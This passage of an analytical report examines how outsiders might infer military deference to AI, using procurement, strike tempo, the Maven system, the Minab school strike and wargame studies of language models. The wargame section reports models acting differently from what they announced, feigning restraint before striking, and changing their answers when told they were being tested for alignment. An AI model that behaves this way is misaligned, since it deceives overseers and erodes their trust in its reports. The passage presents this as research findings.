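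There are also reasons to expect less deference. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick, who helped to write the CSET study, argues that the PLA's centralised decision-making may limit its use of decision-support systems. Wortzel, an analyst quoted in The Washington Times (2025), called implementation "spotty" and pointed to the PLA's dual command, in which a political commissar has equal standing with the commander. Requiring both to agree may slow down an AI proposal, though each may also assume that the other has checked it. Chinese defence experts surveyed in earlier CSET research were concerned about the PLA's ability to develop trustworthy AI, and officers who share that concern may ignore AI recommendations. On balance, the CSET claim justifies only a slightly higher starting estimate of deference.

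### The system Russia planned and the software its troops used

Russia is a useful comparison because the war in Ukraine exposed what its units actually use. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* relies on official military journals and more than 150 Telegram channels and groups, many run by the engineers and volunteers who build software for the front.

Since the early 2000s the Russian defence ministry has been working towards a single automated system to link sensors, commanders and weapons at every level. It wrote standards for terminology, architecture and data, and in 2013 it adopted a Russian operating system, Astra Linux, for its command software. The part for frontline units, the Unified Tactical-Level Control System, was reportedly used in the Kavkaz 2016 exercises and had entered production by 2018. An analyst writing that year could have cited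 both the exercises and the production, which is better evidence than most of what is available on China. But in the field the system suffered from unreliable data links, uneven integration between units and weak resistance to jamming.

Russian troops used software that no ministry had planned for them. They marked targets and artillery positions in AlpineQuest, a map application for hikers, until a version containing spyware began circulating in early 2025. They streamed drone video and coordinated attacks on Discord, a chat service for gamers. The Russian authorities banned Discord in 2024, but many units kept using it through virtual private networks.

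The most successful replacement, Glaz/Groza, came from an unknown developer in 2023 and was in fairly wide use by August 2025. A drone operator places a crosshair on a target and clicks once. Glaz extracts the coordinates and sends them to a tablet running Groza, which calculates range, deflection and elevation from stored firing tables. A fire direction officer passes the result to the guns. The drone operator then marks where the first round lands, and Groza recalculates.

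In this arrangement, people choose the target and send the order, and software does the arithmetic, which doesn't require AI. The officer probably defers to the calculation almost every time, since checking it by hand would take up the time saved. This deference is narrow and, if the tables are right, sensible. An analyst who read only that Russia had automated the link between drones and artillery might imagine something closer to level 4.

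Russian doctrine leaves decisions to the commander at every level. In the planned system, AI would forecast losses and the pace of an advance, then use those forecasts to develop courses of action. Russian specialists put their military's language software at levels 1 to 3 on the nine-level scale of technology readiness, which means early research, and its image recognition at levels 6 to 9. By that assessment, Russian headquarters had little language AI to defer to. But demand is strong because commanders and staff spend more than 55 per cent of their planning time on paperwork. CSIS expects civilian engineers to adapt commercial language models informally for the military. If they do, Russian officers may begin by approving orders and reports drafted by AI software that never appeared in a published tender.

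So purchased software can fail to reach a headquarters, and staff there can use software the military never bought. China has not had a war to push its troops to improvise, but the soldier in Guangxi who nearly typed his unit's training standards into a phone app was using software the PLA had not procured. The chain from request to deference is only one way a headquarters could come to defer to AI, and the 8 per cent in the earlier example does not estimate how likely a whole headquarters is to do so.

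CSIS also found that once a tool works, the Russian military spreads it through training, which makes training a better sign of use than a contract. The Mikhailovskaya Military Artillery Academy teaches Glaz/Groza, as does Arkhangel, a drone school with a ten-day programme. A syllabus could also be evidence of deference if it showed whether students learn to check a firing solution before they send it.

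### Purchases that would tell an analyst more

The word "AI" or "intelligent" in the title of a purchase does little to distinguish militaries that delegate heavily to AI from those that delegate little, because both now buy products described this way. The Reuters review, as printed in Taipei Times (2025), mentions Chinese interest in "visually immersive command centers", which may be little more than large screens. An analyst would learn much more from purchases that affect how people and software share the work.

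| Purchase | Level it points to | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An interface that acts unless someone objects in time | 4 or 5 | It covers only a narrow task, such as blocking a network intruder |
| Software bought together with a cut in headquarters staff | 3 or above | The posts were clerical |
| A log of each recommendation, the officer's response and the time taken | 2 | Engineers want the data to train the next model |
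| A control for rejecting or changing a proposal | 2, weakly | The officers have it and never use it |
| Training in which some of the AI's advice is deliberately wrong | 2 | Few officers take the course |

The useful detail in a software specification is what the system must do when the operator does nothing. A human is in the loop if a proposal lapses after 30 seconds, but only on the loop if the system then proceeds, even if the arrangement is described differently in the covering letter.

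Armies sometimes state their staffing aims openly. Defense One's *Pentagon seeks smarter, self-organizing drones as autonomous-warfare budget is poised to skyrocket* (2026) describes two requests from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that may help a small number of operators direct a much larger number of robots. One of them seeks robots that form teams and carry out missions together. These are research projects, and the number of Americans operating today's drones may not have fallen. Still, analysts can look for similar statements in a rival's requests.

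An analyst can sometimes work out the time available for review even without a stated cut. If a tender specifies five workstations for the officers who approve targets and software that can produce 300 target proposals an hour, each officer would have one minute per proposal at full capacity. The headquarters may rarely run at that rate, but a buyer who expected 12-minute reviews would have ordered more workstations or slower software.

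A buyer can want logs for reasons unrelated to oversight. In 2025 the Russian military began to collect drone footage and link it to each operator's personal number. The records prevent operators from inflating their results, show instructors who is improving, and supply training data for AI. They measure the human's performance, but to measure deference, a log must also record what the software recommended and whether the officer changed it.

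Training with planted errors would be the most informative purchase on the list, since an army has little reason to pay for it unless it wants officers to reject bad advice. Suppose a low-deference force has a 30 per cent chance of publishing a request for such training, and a high-deference force a 5 per cent chance. An analyst who initially put the probability of high deference at 50 per cent would lower it to about 14 per cent after finding a request, but raise it only to 58 per cent after finding none. By contrast, if 95 per cent of high-deference forces and 90 per cent of low-deference ones buy something with "AI" in the title, finding such a purchase would raise the estimate only from 50 to 51 per cent.

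Probasco and colleagues largely left out requests for education and training, which they plan to cover later, so their study can't settle whether the PLA has asked for anything of this kind. Such requests would be worth looking for after June 2026, when PLA Daily warned about sycophantic AI and, as Liu reported, called for action against it. Someone with access to the archive could also search for controls by counting how often terms such as "human in the loop", "explainable" and "traceability" occur in decision-support requests. McFaul and colleagues already have these terms among their keywords, but they use them to decide whether a notice concerns AI. The count would need to exclude false matches, since "traceability", for instance, may refer to spare parts.

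A government that wanted to look careful could easily add "human in the loop" to its tenders. Faking a training course would be harder because it would take instructors, simulators and officers' time, and the course would still teach some officers to reject bad advice.

### What secrecy hides and sellers inflate

The public record leaves out some of the most important purchases. According to McFaul and colleagues, a firm that does well on an open contract can gain access to follow-on contracts that are not public. A successful prototype may therefore disappear from the record just as a headquarters begins to use it. Failed prototypes disappear too, so an outside observer cannot tell the two apart.

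Military suppliers in China, by contrast, gain subsidies and prestige as well as revenue, so they have good reason to describe a database with a few automatic alerts as intelligent decision-making. Journalists can exaggerate further. Army Recognition's *Chinese army adopts DeepSeek to integrate AI into battlefield operations* concluded that China was "standardizing" on DeepSeek across parts of the PLA, based on the same Reuters review that could not confirm whether all the products existed. The inflated reporting that Lim described may also extend to AI, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2025) argues that Xi may not know how well the PLA's AI decision models work.

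These two biases don't cancel out, because they affect different stages. Inflated claims make it seem that there are more projects at the request and contract stages than there are, while secrecy hides the smaller number that reach a command post. An analyst who halves every claim to allow for salesmanship will still have the wrong list of systems.

Procurement records may also omit rules about how officers handle proposals, even when the PLA isn't hiding them. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA published such specific requests, even for space and cyber operations, partly because it needed commercial firms to respond. An army does not need a contractor to decide how long an officer should spend on a proposal or what happens to an officer who rejects too many. Its own staff write those rules, so there may be no purchase to find. The PLA may also write less candid requests now that it knows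 foreigners are reading them. If it publishes fewer requests for decision support after February 2026, when the CSET study appeared, an analyst should consider concealment before concluding that the PLA has lost interest.

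## What the speed of operations reveals

A government can stop publishing tenders, but it can't easily hide how fast its forces fight. It usually announces how many targets it has hit, satellites photograph the damage, and people near the explosions post videos. An outsider can use these to estimate a force's *tempo*, the rate at which it makes and carries out decisions. A high tempo doesn't by itself prove that officers deferred to AI, even though they seem unlikely to have studied each target if their force hit a thousand in a day.

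A strike count measures output, but officers may have made the decisions behind the strikes a minute earlier or a year earlier. In the example of the two invented headquarters, an observer who counted explosions would think South was about 50 percent busier than North, and would learn nothing about South's 20-second reviews.

### How many reviewers a thousand targets need

Staffing connects output to scrutiny. If each target needs one review, then:

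decisions per day = reviewers × minutes each works ÷ minutes per decision

Suppose a force hits 1,000 targets in a day and each reviewer works a 12-hour shift, or 720 minutes. The force needs 1,000 × 30 ÷ 720, or about 42 reviewers, to give each target 30 minutes. With 20 reviewers, each target gets 20 × 720 ÷ 1,000, or 14.4 minutes, which is still longer than North's officer takes. At South's pace of 20 seconds per target, one officer could approve all 1,000 in under six hours. The daily target count therefore fits either level 2 or level 3 on the delegation scale, and an analyst can't choose between them without knowing how many reviewers were working.

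Forty-two reviewers would not be many for a large command. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes an assessment of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The cell had more than 2,000 staff. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched its performance with about 20 people and the Maven software. Many of the 2,000 presumably collected and passed on data, and the comparison leaves out how long anyone spent on a decision, so it doesn't show that scrutiny fell a hundredfold.

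The formula treats review as one step, but American targets go through several. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes a process in which staff nominate a target, lawyers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. The formula applies to each step, and the step with the fewest people sets the limit. If one three-star officer approved 1,000 targets in a single shift, each would get 43 seconds, even if 42 analysts had already given each target half an hour of review. Anyone looking for deference should therefore try to find the step with the fewest people before counting the whole staff.

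Preparation loosens the limit much more than extra staff does. If 20 reviewers start work 60 days before the war, the time available for each of the 1,000 targets rises from 14.4 minutes to 14.4 hours. But a careful decision can go out of date before anyone acts on it, so it also matters whether someone rechecked the targets before launch.

### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. The declared American total of targets struck passed 2,000 after four days and reached 5,500 by 11 March. CENTCOM, the US command responsible for the Middle East, put the total at more than 13,000 by 6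 April in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026).

Based on these totals, the daily average was about 330 targets for the rest of the first four days, 500 over the following week and 290 after that. The pace on the opening day was at least twice that of any later period. A target list prepared in advance would produce this pattern, but so would surprise and a full stock of missiles.

The US certainly had a prepared list of targets. Caine said the first day resulted from "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning and refinement", as quoted in New Kerala's *US Reveals Epic Fury*. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, each with its own number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. One person familiar with the planning told the Post that staff added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the attack. That left less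 time for slow review than there was for targets chosen years earlier, but even a few weeks is a long time by the standards of the formula.

The Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026) reported 4,000 "dynamic" targets, which appeared after the aircraft had taken off and so could not have been on any list prepared in advance. That is about 105 a day over 38 days, a better figure for judging haste than the 1,000 that made the headlines. At North's 12 minutes each, two officers on 12-hour shifts could review 105 targets a day. In practice the targets would have come in bursts, and a missile launcher may drive away before the 12 minutes are up.

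*Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), by the civilian harm monitor Airwars, compared the campaign's opening days with earlier wars, using the numbers each military declared.

| Campaign | Targets declared | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| US and Israel in Iran, 2026 | About 4,000 in four days | 1,000 |
| Israel in Gaza, October 2023 | 11,000 in 23 days | 478 |
| Israel in Lebanon, September 2024 | 1,600 in the first 24 hours | Fell to 280 later that week |
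| Israel in Iran, June 2025 | 900 in 12 days | 75 |
| US in Yemen, 2025 | More than 1,000 in 52 days | Just under 20 |
| US-led coalition against Islamic State, from 2014 | About 3,000 in six months | About 16 |

The figure for Iran in 2026 combines two air forces. By Airwars' count, each averaged about 500 targets a day, nearly the same as Israel's average in Gaza in 2023. Israel hit several hundred more targets on its first day in Lebanon than the United States did on its first day in Iran.

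The Israeli half of the total is also an estimate. Israel declared 500 targets on the first day, and Airwars assumed that this rate had continued. A week later, an Israeli official told the Post that the air force had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, or nearly 1.8 strikes per target. If that ratio also held at the start, the 2,500 strikes that Israel had declared by 5 March correspond to about 1,400 targets, compared with Airwars' estimate of 2,000. The campaign would still be faster than most of the others in the table, but by a smaller margin.

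Airwars warns that targets, strikes and munitions are different things and that militaries follow no common standard for reporting them. A military could count a base with five buildings as one target or five. A government that wants to look fast can choose the higher count, and a rival cannot easily check 13,000 entries against satellite images.

### What Maven speeds up

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone video with image-recognition software. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir replaced it. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project, puts satellite images, radar, drone video and intercepted signals on a single map. In 2024 CENTCOM's version drew on 179 data sources. The software draws a yellow box around a possible target. A user can select it, compare the available weapons by time,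 distance and fuel, and order the strike from the same screen. Staff could also ask questions about the data in ordinary English using a language model, which was Anthropic's Claude during the opening of the war.

In Iran, according to the Post, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. That puts it at level 2 or 3, depending on what the humans did next. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", which would be true at either level.

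Much of the time Maven saves is in work done before anyone makes a decision. Drew Cukor, the project's first director, told an interviewer that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and only 3 per cent analysing it. At that ratio, an analyst who needed 100 minutes per target would spend 97 collecting the material and three thinking about it. If software cut the collecting to seven minutes, the analyst would finish ten times as many targets and still think about each one for three minutes. So a tenfold rise in output, the gain CSIS attributes to Maven, need not mean less scrutiny per target.

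Judgement could still have suffered. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor (2026) that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small", but he gave no figure. CSIS takes the opposite view, that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing the quality of judgement, but it relies partly on unpublished documents from Palantir, which sells the software. An analyst would need to know the number of reviewers to decide between these views. The Post reported that the military was "surging analysts" to vet targets, but not how many.

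*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, goes much further, calling the first day's total "unachievable by humans alone". If this means that people could not have chosen and checked 1,000 targets, it is true only if they had to do so that day. As the formula shows, 20 people with two months could have spent more than a working day on each target. The US military also described the firepower of the first 24 hours as roughly double that of the first 24 hours in Iraq in 2003, long before Maven. Firepower and targets are different measures, but a doubling over 23 years does little to suggest that human planners had reached their limit.

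RUSI's claim is more plausible for work that nobody can do in advance, such as reassigning aircraft across a whole theatre when hundreds of targets move. Even then, the claim is about how much the software did, and RUSI acknowledges that the degree of human oversight remains unclear.

The claims also tend to get stronger as they are repeated. CSIS wrote that the United States used Maven "to help strike" more than 1,000 targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that Claude and Maven together "suggested roughly 1,000 targets on day one". An analyst who took the second wording literally would conclude that every target on the opening day began as an AI proposal, which is hard to reconcile with a database that people had been filling for decades.

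By July, Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, according to Axios sources cited by O'Connor. Maven can rank and re-rank a list quickly, but it evidently did not keep supplying new targets that commanders thought worth hitting.

### The school at Minab

One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) puts the toll at 157 or more, most of them children. Within days, critics were blaming AI. If outsiders could trace the error to Maven, that would be good evidence of deference, because a wrong recommendation would have passed through every human check.

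The immediate cause was outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which officers at CENTCOM used to work out the coordinates, according to people briefed on the preliminary inquiry who spoke to The New York Times (2026). The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base, but a wall had separated the two since about 2015. An intelligence analyst recorded the change in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation cited by The Decoder. The tool the analyst used had no link to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Reviewers looked at the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the record.

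Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, concluded from interviews with former military officials that people were at fault. The base was the kind of fixed target that planners choose long in advance, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that software could have prevented the strike by comparing old and new satellite images or searching the web for the school. A former senior official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list.

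This account convincingly explains where the error came from. It explains less well why nobody caught it, and Maven may have contributed to that. A wrong record looks more reliable when it appears on a modern screen with exact coordinates and a high priority. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports a preliminary CENTCOM assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated list "without adequate human supervision", but also that officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Both can be true if Maven had assembled the AI-generated list from the old database.

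CNN's reporting complicates the case for inferring deference. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, wrote that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that their intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two sources said they did so for "expediency", in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war. If that is right, the commanders accepted the list but overrode the warning that came with it. The crew of the USS Vincennes also overrode a correct machine in 1988. Whether the commanders at Minab look deferential or headstrong therefore depends on whether an observer sees a log of only their approvals or a log of the warnings.

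Without Maven, the bad record would still have been in the database, the analyst's note would still have been in the wrong tool, and commanders would still have been in a hurry. With a correct record, the school would probably have come off the list, whatever Maven did with the rest. So old data was close to a necessary cause, and AI was at most a contributing one. AI might have contributed by speeding up the operation. Three people familiar with vetting told the Post that, given the operation's speed and scale, older targets may not have received an updated check. Without Maven, CENTCOM might have tried to strike fewer targets on the first day and had time to check the school, or it might have tried to strike just as many with even less checking.

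Maven's records could narrow this down. They might show whether the school was already on the list before the software ranked it, whether the screen displayed the age of the imagery, and how long the approving officer looked. The investigator submitted a first report in April. By early July, the military had not begun the full intelligence review that normally follows a strike of this kind, although one official told CNN that the internal investigation was meant to replace it. In late November the Pentagon had still not released its findings, and O'Connor was citing press reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. After nine months, outsiders could not separate these causes, even with leaks from inside the Pentagon and senators demanding the report. They would probably have much less evidence about a similar error by the PLA.

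### How PLA writers read the campaign

Chinese officers also had to judge American reliance on AI from a distance. Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that an enthusiastic commentary in PLA Daily described the campaign as the first to integrate AI into the entire cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to identifying targets, planning strikes and assessing results. The commentary called on the PLA to speed up its own adoption of AI.

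Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war*, an opinion piece by a retired US Army officer, surveys a wider range of authors. Xu Fangming, of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, wrote on 13 April that the war had accelerated a shift from "human-led linear killing" to networks in which AI connects sensors and weapons. Theorists at the National University of Defense Technology examined Maven by name and placed AI throughout the process of finding and striking targets, instead of at a single decision.

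Kuang Lasheng, another researcher at the academy, was more careful than the commentators who thought the pace was beyond human ability. In Kuang's view, as in the point about prepared lists, the Americans could target quickly because they had spent years on human intelligence, technical collection, studies of daily routines and rehearsals, and the AI worked from that material. Even a powerful algorithm is of little use with unreliable or outdated data.

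It is hard to say how much of this came from American statements, because Breaking Defense does not trace the Chinese authors' sources. Plenty of such statements were available. Cooper praised the AI tools in a video briefing on 11 March. The next day Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a Palantir conference that staff could now go from identifying a target to acting on it "all from one system". PLA Daily's phrase about the entire cycle resembles Stanley's description, but that doesn't prove borrowing, since Chinese authors could also have used press reports, satellite images or their own intelligence services.

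An analyst should still assume a good deal of overlap and, as with Lim and the CSET study, avoid counting the same evidence twice. Both armies also had reasons to favour the explanation that AI had made the campaign fast. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced an "AI-first" strategy in January, a month before the war, and the PLA had been calling for intelligentized warfare for years.

For these reasons, the Chinese commentary is almost no help in estimating how far the American military defers to AI. It is somewhat better evidence of what the PLA wants to build, though Breaking Defense notes that much of the research predates the war and that none of it proves a change in doctrine or purchasing. An author who already believed in AI-led targeting would have found support for it in almost any fast campaign.

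### Gaza and the insiders

Israel's campaign in Gaza also had a high tempo, but the evidence about review times came from people's accounts. According to reporting by +972 Magazine that Airwars summarises, before October 2023 the Israeli air force would run out of worthwhile targets if it attacked 100 to 200 a day. An AI system called Habsora, or "The Gospel", then allowed it to find new ones much faster and for longer. The earlier shortage is informative because it concerns the supply of targets rather than the number of bombs dropped. If a force used to run out of targets and no longer does, it has changed how it finds them or loosened its rules about what counts as a target.

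Outsiders could not have told from the number of targets how carefully officers reviewed each one. Israel declared an average of 478 targets a day in the first weeks of the war. If each received North's 12 minutes, eight reviewers on 12-hour shifts could have handled them. If each received 20 seconds, as one insider described for the Lavender system, a single reviewer could have finished in under three hours. Any large headquarters could have staffed either kind of review. Outsiders learned of the brief reviews only because people who had taken part spoke to journalists.

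The Israeli military rejected the insiders' account when it appeared in April 2024. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The existence of such rules doesn't directly contradict the insiders, who described what staff did in practice, but the two descriptions of Lavender do conflict. Lavender belongs at level 1 if it only brought together existing intelligence, and at level 2 or 3 if it marked people as suspected militants for an officer to confirm.

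The insiders' evidence also has weaknesses, because they were anonymous, may have seen only one unit or period, and were more likely to talk if they objected to the practice. Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports of seconds-long reviews for other reasons. Even so, an analyst would learn more about deference from one credible witness who timed a review than from a perfect count of every strike in the war.

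### When timing does reveal automation

More staff can raise the number of decisions a headquarters makes in a day, but they can't make any one person react faster. The delay between an event and the response is therefore better evidence of machine decision-making than a daily total. If a response comes faster than a person could notice the event, decide and act, a machine made it, though a machine may also have made a slow response.

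A fast response is stronger evidence for automation than a slow response is against it, as an invented example shows. Suppose an automated air defence fires within one second of detecting a missile in 40 per cent of engagements, and otherwise waits for a better shot. Suppose also that when a crew must approve each shot, observers would record a response that fast only 1 per cent of the time, because of measurement errors. An analyst who initially puts the probability of automation at 50 per cent should raise it to about 98 per cent after seeing one fast response, but lower it only to about 38 per cent after seeing one slow response.

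The rule works only if the force did not know what was coming. A crew that expects a missile at noon, as it might in a scheduled drill, can decide at 11:59 to fire. Response time must also be measured from when the force's own sensors could first have detected the event, which an outsider may have to guess. A machine can also react quickly without AI, as a landmine does. A fast response puts one kind of decision at level 4 or 5 but doesn't show who decided to switch the system on.

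Intermediate delays can sometimes distinguish level 2 from level 3. If a force hits an unforeseeable target 30 seconds after it appears, an officer may have had time to press a button but not to carry out North's 12-minute check. An analyst can learn no more from a ten-minute delay than from strike counts. According to PLA Daily, American forces already achieved delays that short in Iraq in 2003, without anything like Maven.

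For the campaign against Iran, the most useful figures would be the delays between detection and strike for the 4,000 dynamic targets. The Department of War published only the total number of these targets at the ceasefire, which doesn't show whether a typical delay was 30 seconds or an hour.

Automation is also much easier to hide from this test than to fake. An engineer can add a 90-second pause to an automatic system, and to outsiders it will look like the work of a careful crew. The pause would do little harm when a force is bombing targets from a list, but it could be fatal against an incoming missile, so fast responses are most likely to show up in air defence and other tasks where waiting is dangerous.

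## What reactions in a crisis reveal

A military can add a pause to disguise how fast an automatic system decides, but the pause does not hide what the system chooses. If AI systems chose differently from human leaders in a recognisable way, a rival's choices, such as whether it answers a warning shot with talks or a missile, could tell an opponent something about how far it defers to AI. Language models are the AI most likely to advise leaders on such choices, and researchers have now tested many of them in simulated crises. The results are useful to an analyst only if they contain a pattern that distinguishes models from people and also holds for models the researchers did not test.

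### Experts and models in the same wargame

In *Human vs. Machine*, the best-known comparison of human and AI decisions in a crisis, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) divided 214 people with academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds into 48 teams. Each team advised a US president during a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait, in which a carrier group faced a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels. In the first move, the teams set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they planned what to do after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams in the same game.

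GPT-3.5 matched the humans' frequency on 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. Some of the differences were towards restraint. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon do the targeting. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when it was given instructions that included avoiding escalation of the crisis than when it was not.

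Lamparth and colleagues also found no significant difference in the actions the models chose when every member of a team was described as a "strict pacifist" or as an "aggressive sociopath". This consistency may be a sign of AI advice, since a real cabinet usually behaves differently when a hawk replaces a dove. But an opponent could recognise it only by watching the same government handle similar crises under several leaders.

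All three models are now obsolete, and a newer comparison found no clear line between models and people. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the briefings and lists of possible actions that students at US universities had used in four crisis exercises, including one about Greenland and one about Taiwan. The models picked the same action as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of cases in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.39 with the students included, so the students differed from the models hardly more than the models differed from one another. The comparison used students rather than heads of government, and the two rounds covered only 63 and 45 decisions, but the results give little support to the idea of a common "AI style".

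### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London looked for strategic habits in much longer games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers modelled loosely on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

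Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options, described in words, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that pushed the action one to three steps higher, and the opponent never learned that it was an accident.

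At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes. In roughly 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight options that conceded something. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which happened 45 times.

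| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The models also differed in how reliably they did what they announced. Gemini did so only about half the time. Claude did so in 84 per cent of its low-level actions, but went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of its mid-level ones. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost them all, but it reached tactical nuclear use in every game with one. Its opponents had judged it by its earlier restraint, and in several games they predicted caution just before it struck.

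The refusal to concede is the most promising candidate for a signature, because human leaders sometimes concede, as Khrushchev did when he withdrew his missiles from Cuba. But no humans played Payne's game, and its rules reward escalation. The side that acts more forcefully gains territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a large enough gain wins outright, so a person who wanted to win might never have conceded either. The effect of deadlines is also uncertain, because the evidence for GPT-5.2 comes from a dozen games and, as Payne acknowledges, the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios.

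### Similar models under other rules

Two other studies changed the game and saw much less nuclear use. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in which the AI players set their own aims and wrote their own moves. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after the designers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. They turned to nuclear strikes only when the designers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times and can't say whether the self-chosen aims or the free-form moves explain why their results differ from Payne's.

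Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 answers to single multiple-choice questions from eight models. On the questions about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 was one of those models, yet it used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's study. Part of the gap arises because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28 per cent of games that long. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the setting of Payne's games, including the opponent's moves, the score and the deadlines.

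So even if an opponent knows which model a military uses, that model has no fixed rate of escalation to look up. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which five models all escalated suddenly during a simulated 14-day crisis, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in the timing.

### What an outsider doesn't know about the rival's system

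An outside analyst usually doesn't know which model a foreign command uses, and the choice matters. In the multiple-choice study, Baidu's ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 per cent of its answers about escalation, while GLM, also Chinese, did so in 23 per cent. The country being advised mattered even more. Averaged across the models, the rate was 10 per cent for the United States and 31 per cent for North Korea.

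The instructions that a military writes for its model are private too, and a single sentence can change the results. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to start a war. In half of the runs, the prompt began with "You are tested for alignment with human values". With that sentence, the average score fell from about 21 to 7, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell from 27 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest effect on the scores of 17 models when the sentence was absent, but civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 when it was included. An opponent who tested the same model with slightly different instructions could therefore misjudge both how willing it is to start a war and why.

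The language a model reasons in is another hidden setting that can affect its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had models advise a nuclear-armed state that was already beating a defenceless opponent. Given the question in English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English, but in only 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Several other models, including GPT-5.2, launched nearly every time in any language. Touchent also tested French and Portuguese, while Jensen and colleagues wrote all their prompts in English. A PLA headquarters would presumably run its software in Chinese, which neither study tested.

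Staff officers then edit what the model proposes. Groups differ in how readily they follow advice, as Kahn and colleagues found, so two armies with the same model could act quite differently. Even a perfect match between a rival's actions and a known model's advice would not prove that anyone deferred to it. In North, the more careful of the two invented headquarters, every approved strike would match the software's recommendation, even though an officer had checked it.

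Model updates soon make any profile outdated. Payne published results on GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 in February 2026. By September, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 were being tested by Chupilkin, who warned that companies can change their models without notice. A military that runs a model on its own computers may update it less often, but outsiders would not know when it did.

### How many decisions it would take

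Even if all these obstacles disappeared, a crisis would involve too few decisions to show whether the model or human leaders were making them. Suppose an analyst knows that human leaders escalate in 30 per cent of comparable decisions and that the rival's model does so in 50 per cent. One escalation is then 0.5 ÷ 0.3, or about 1.7, times as likely if the model is deciding as if human leaders are, and one act of restraint is 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.7, times as likely.

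These likelihood ratios multiply from one independent decision to the next, so it is easier to add their logarithms. If the model is deciding, it escalates half the time, and the average gain per decision is:

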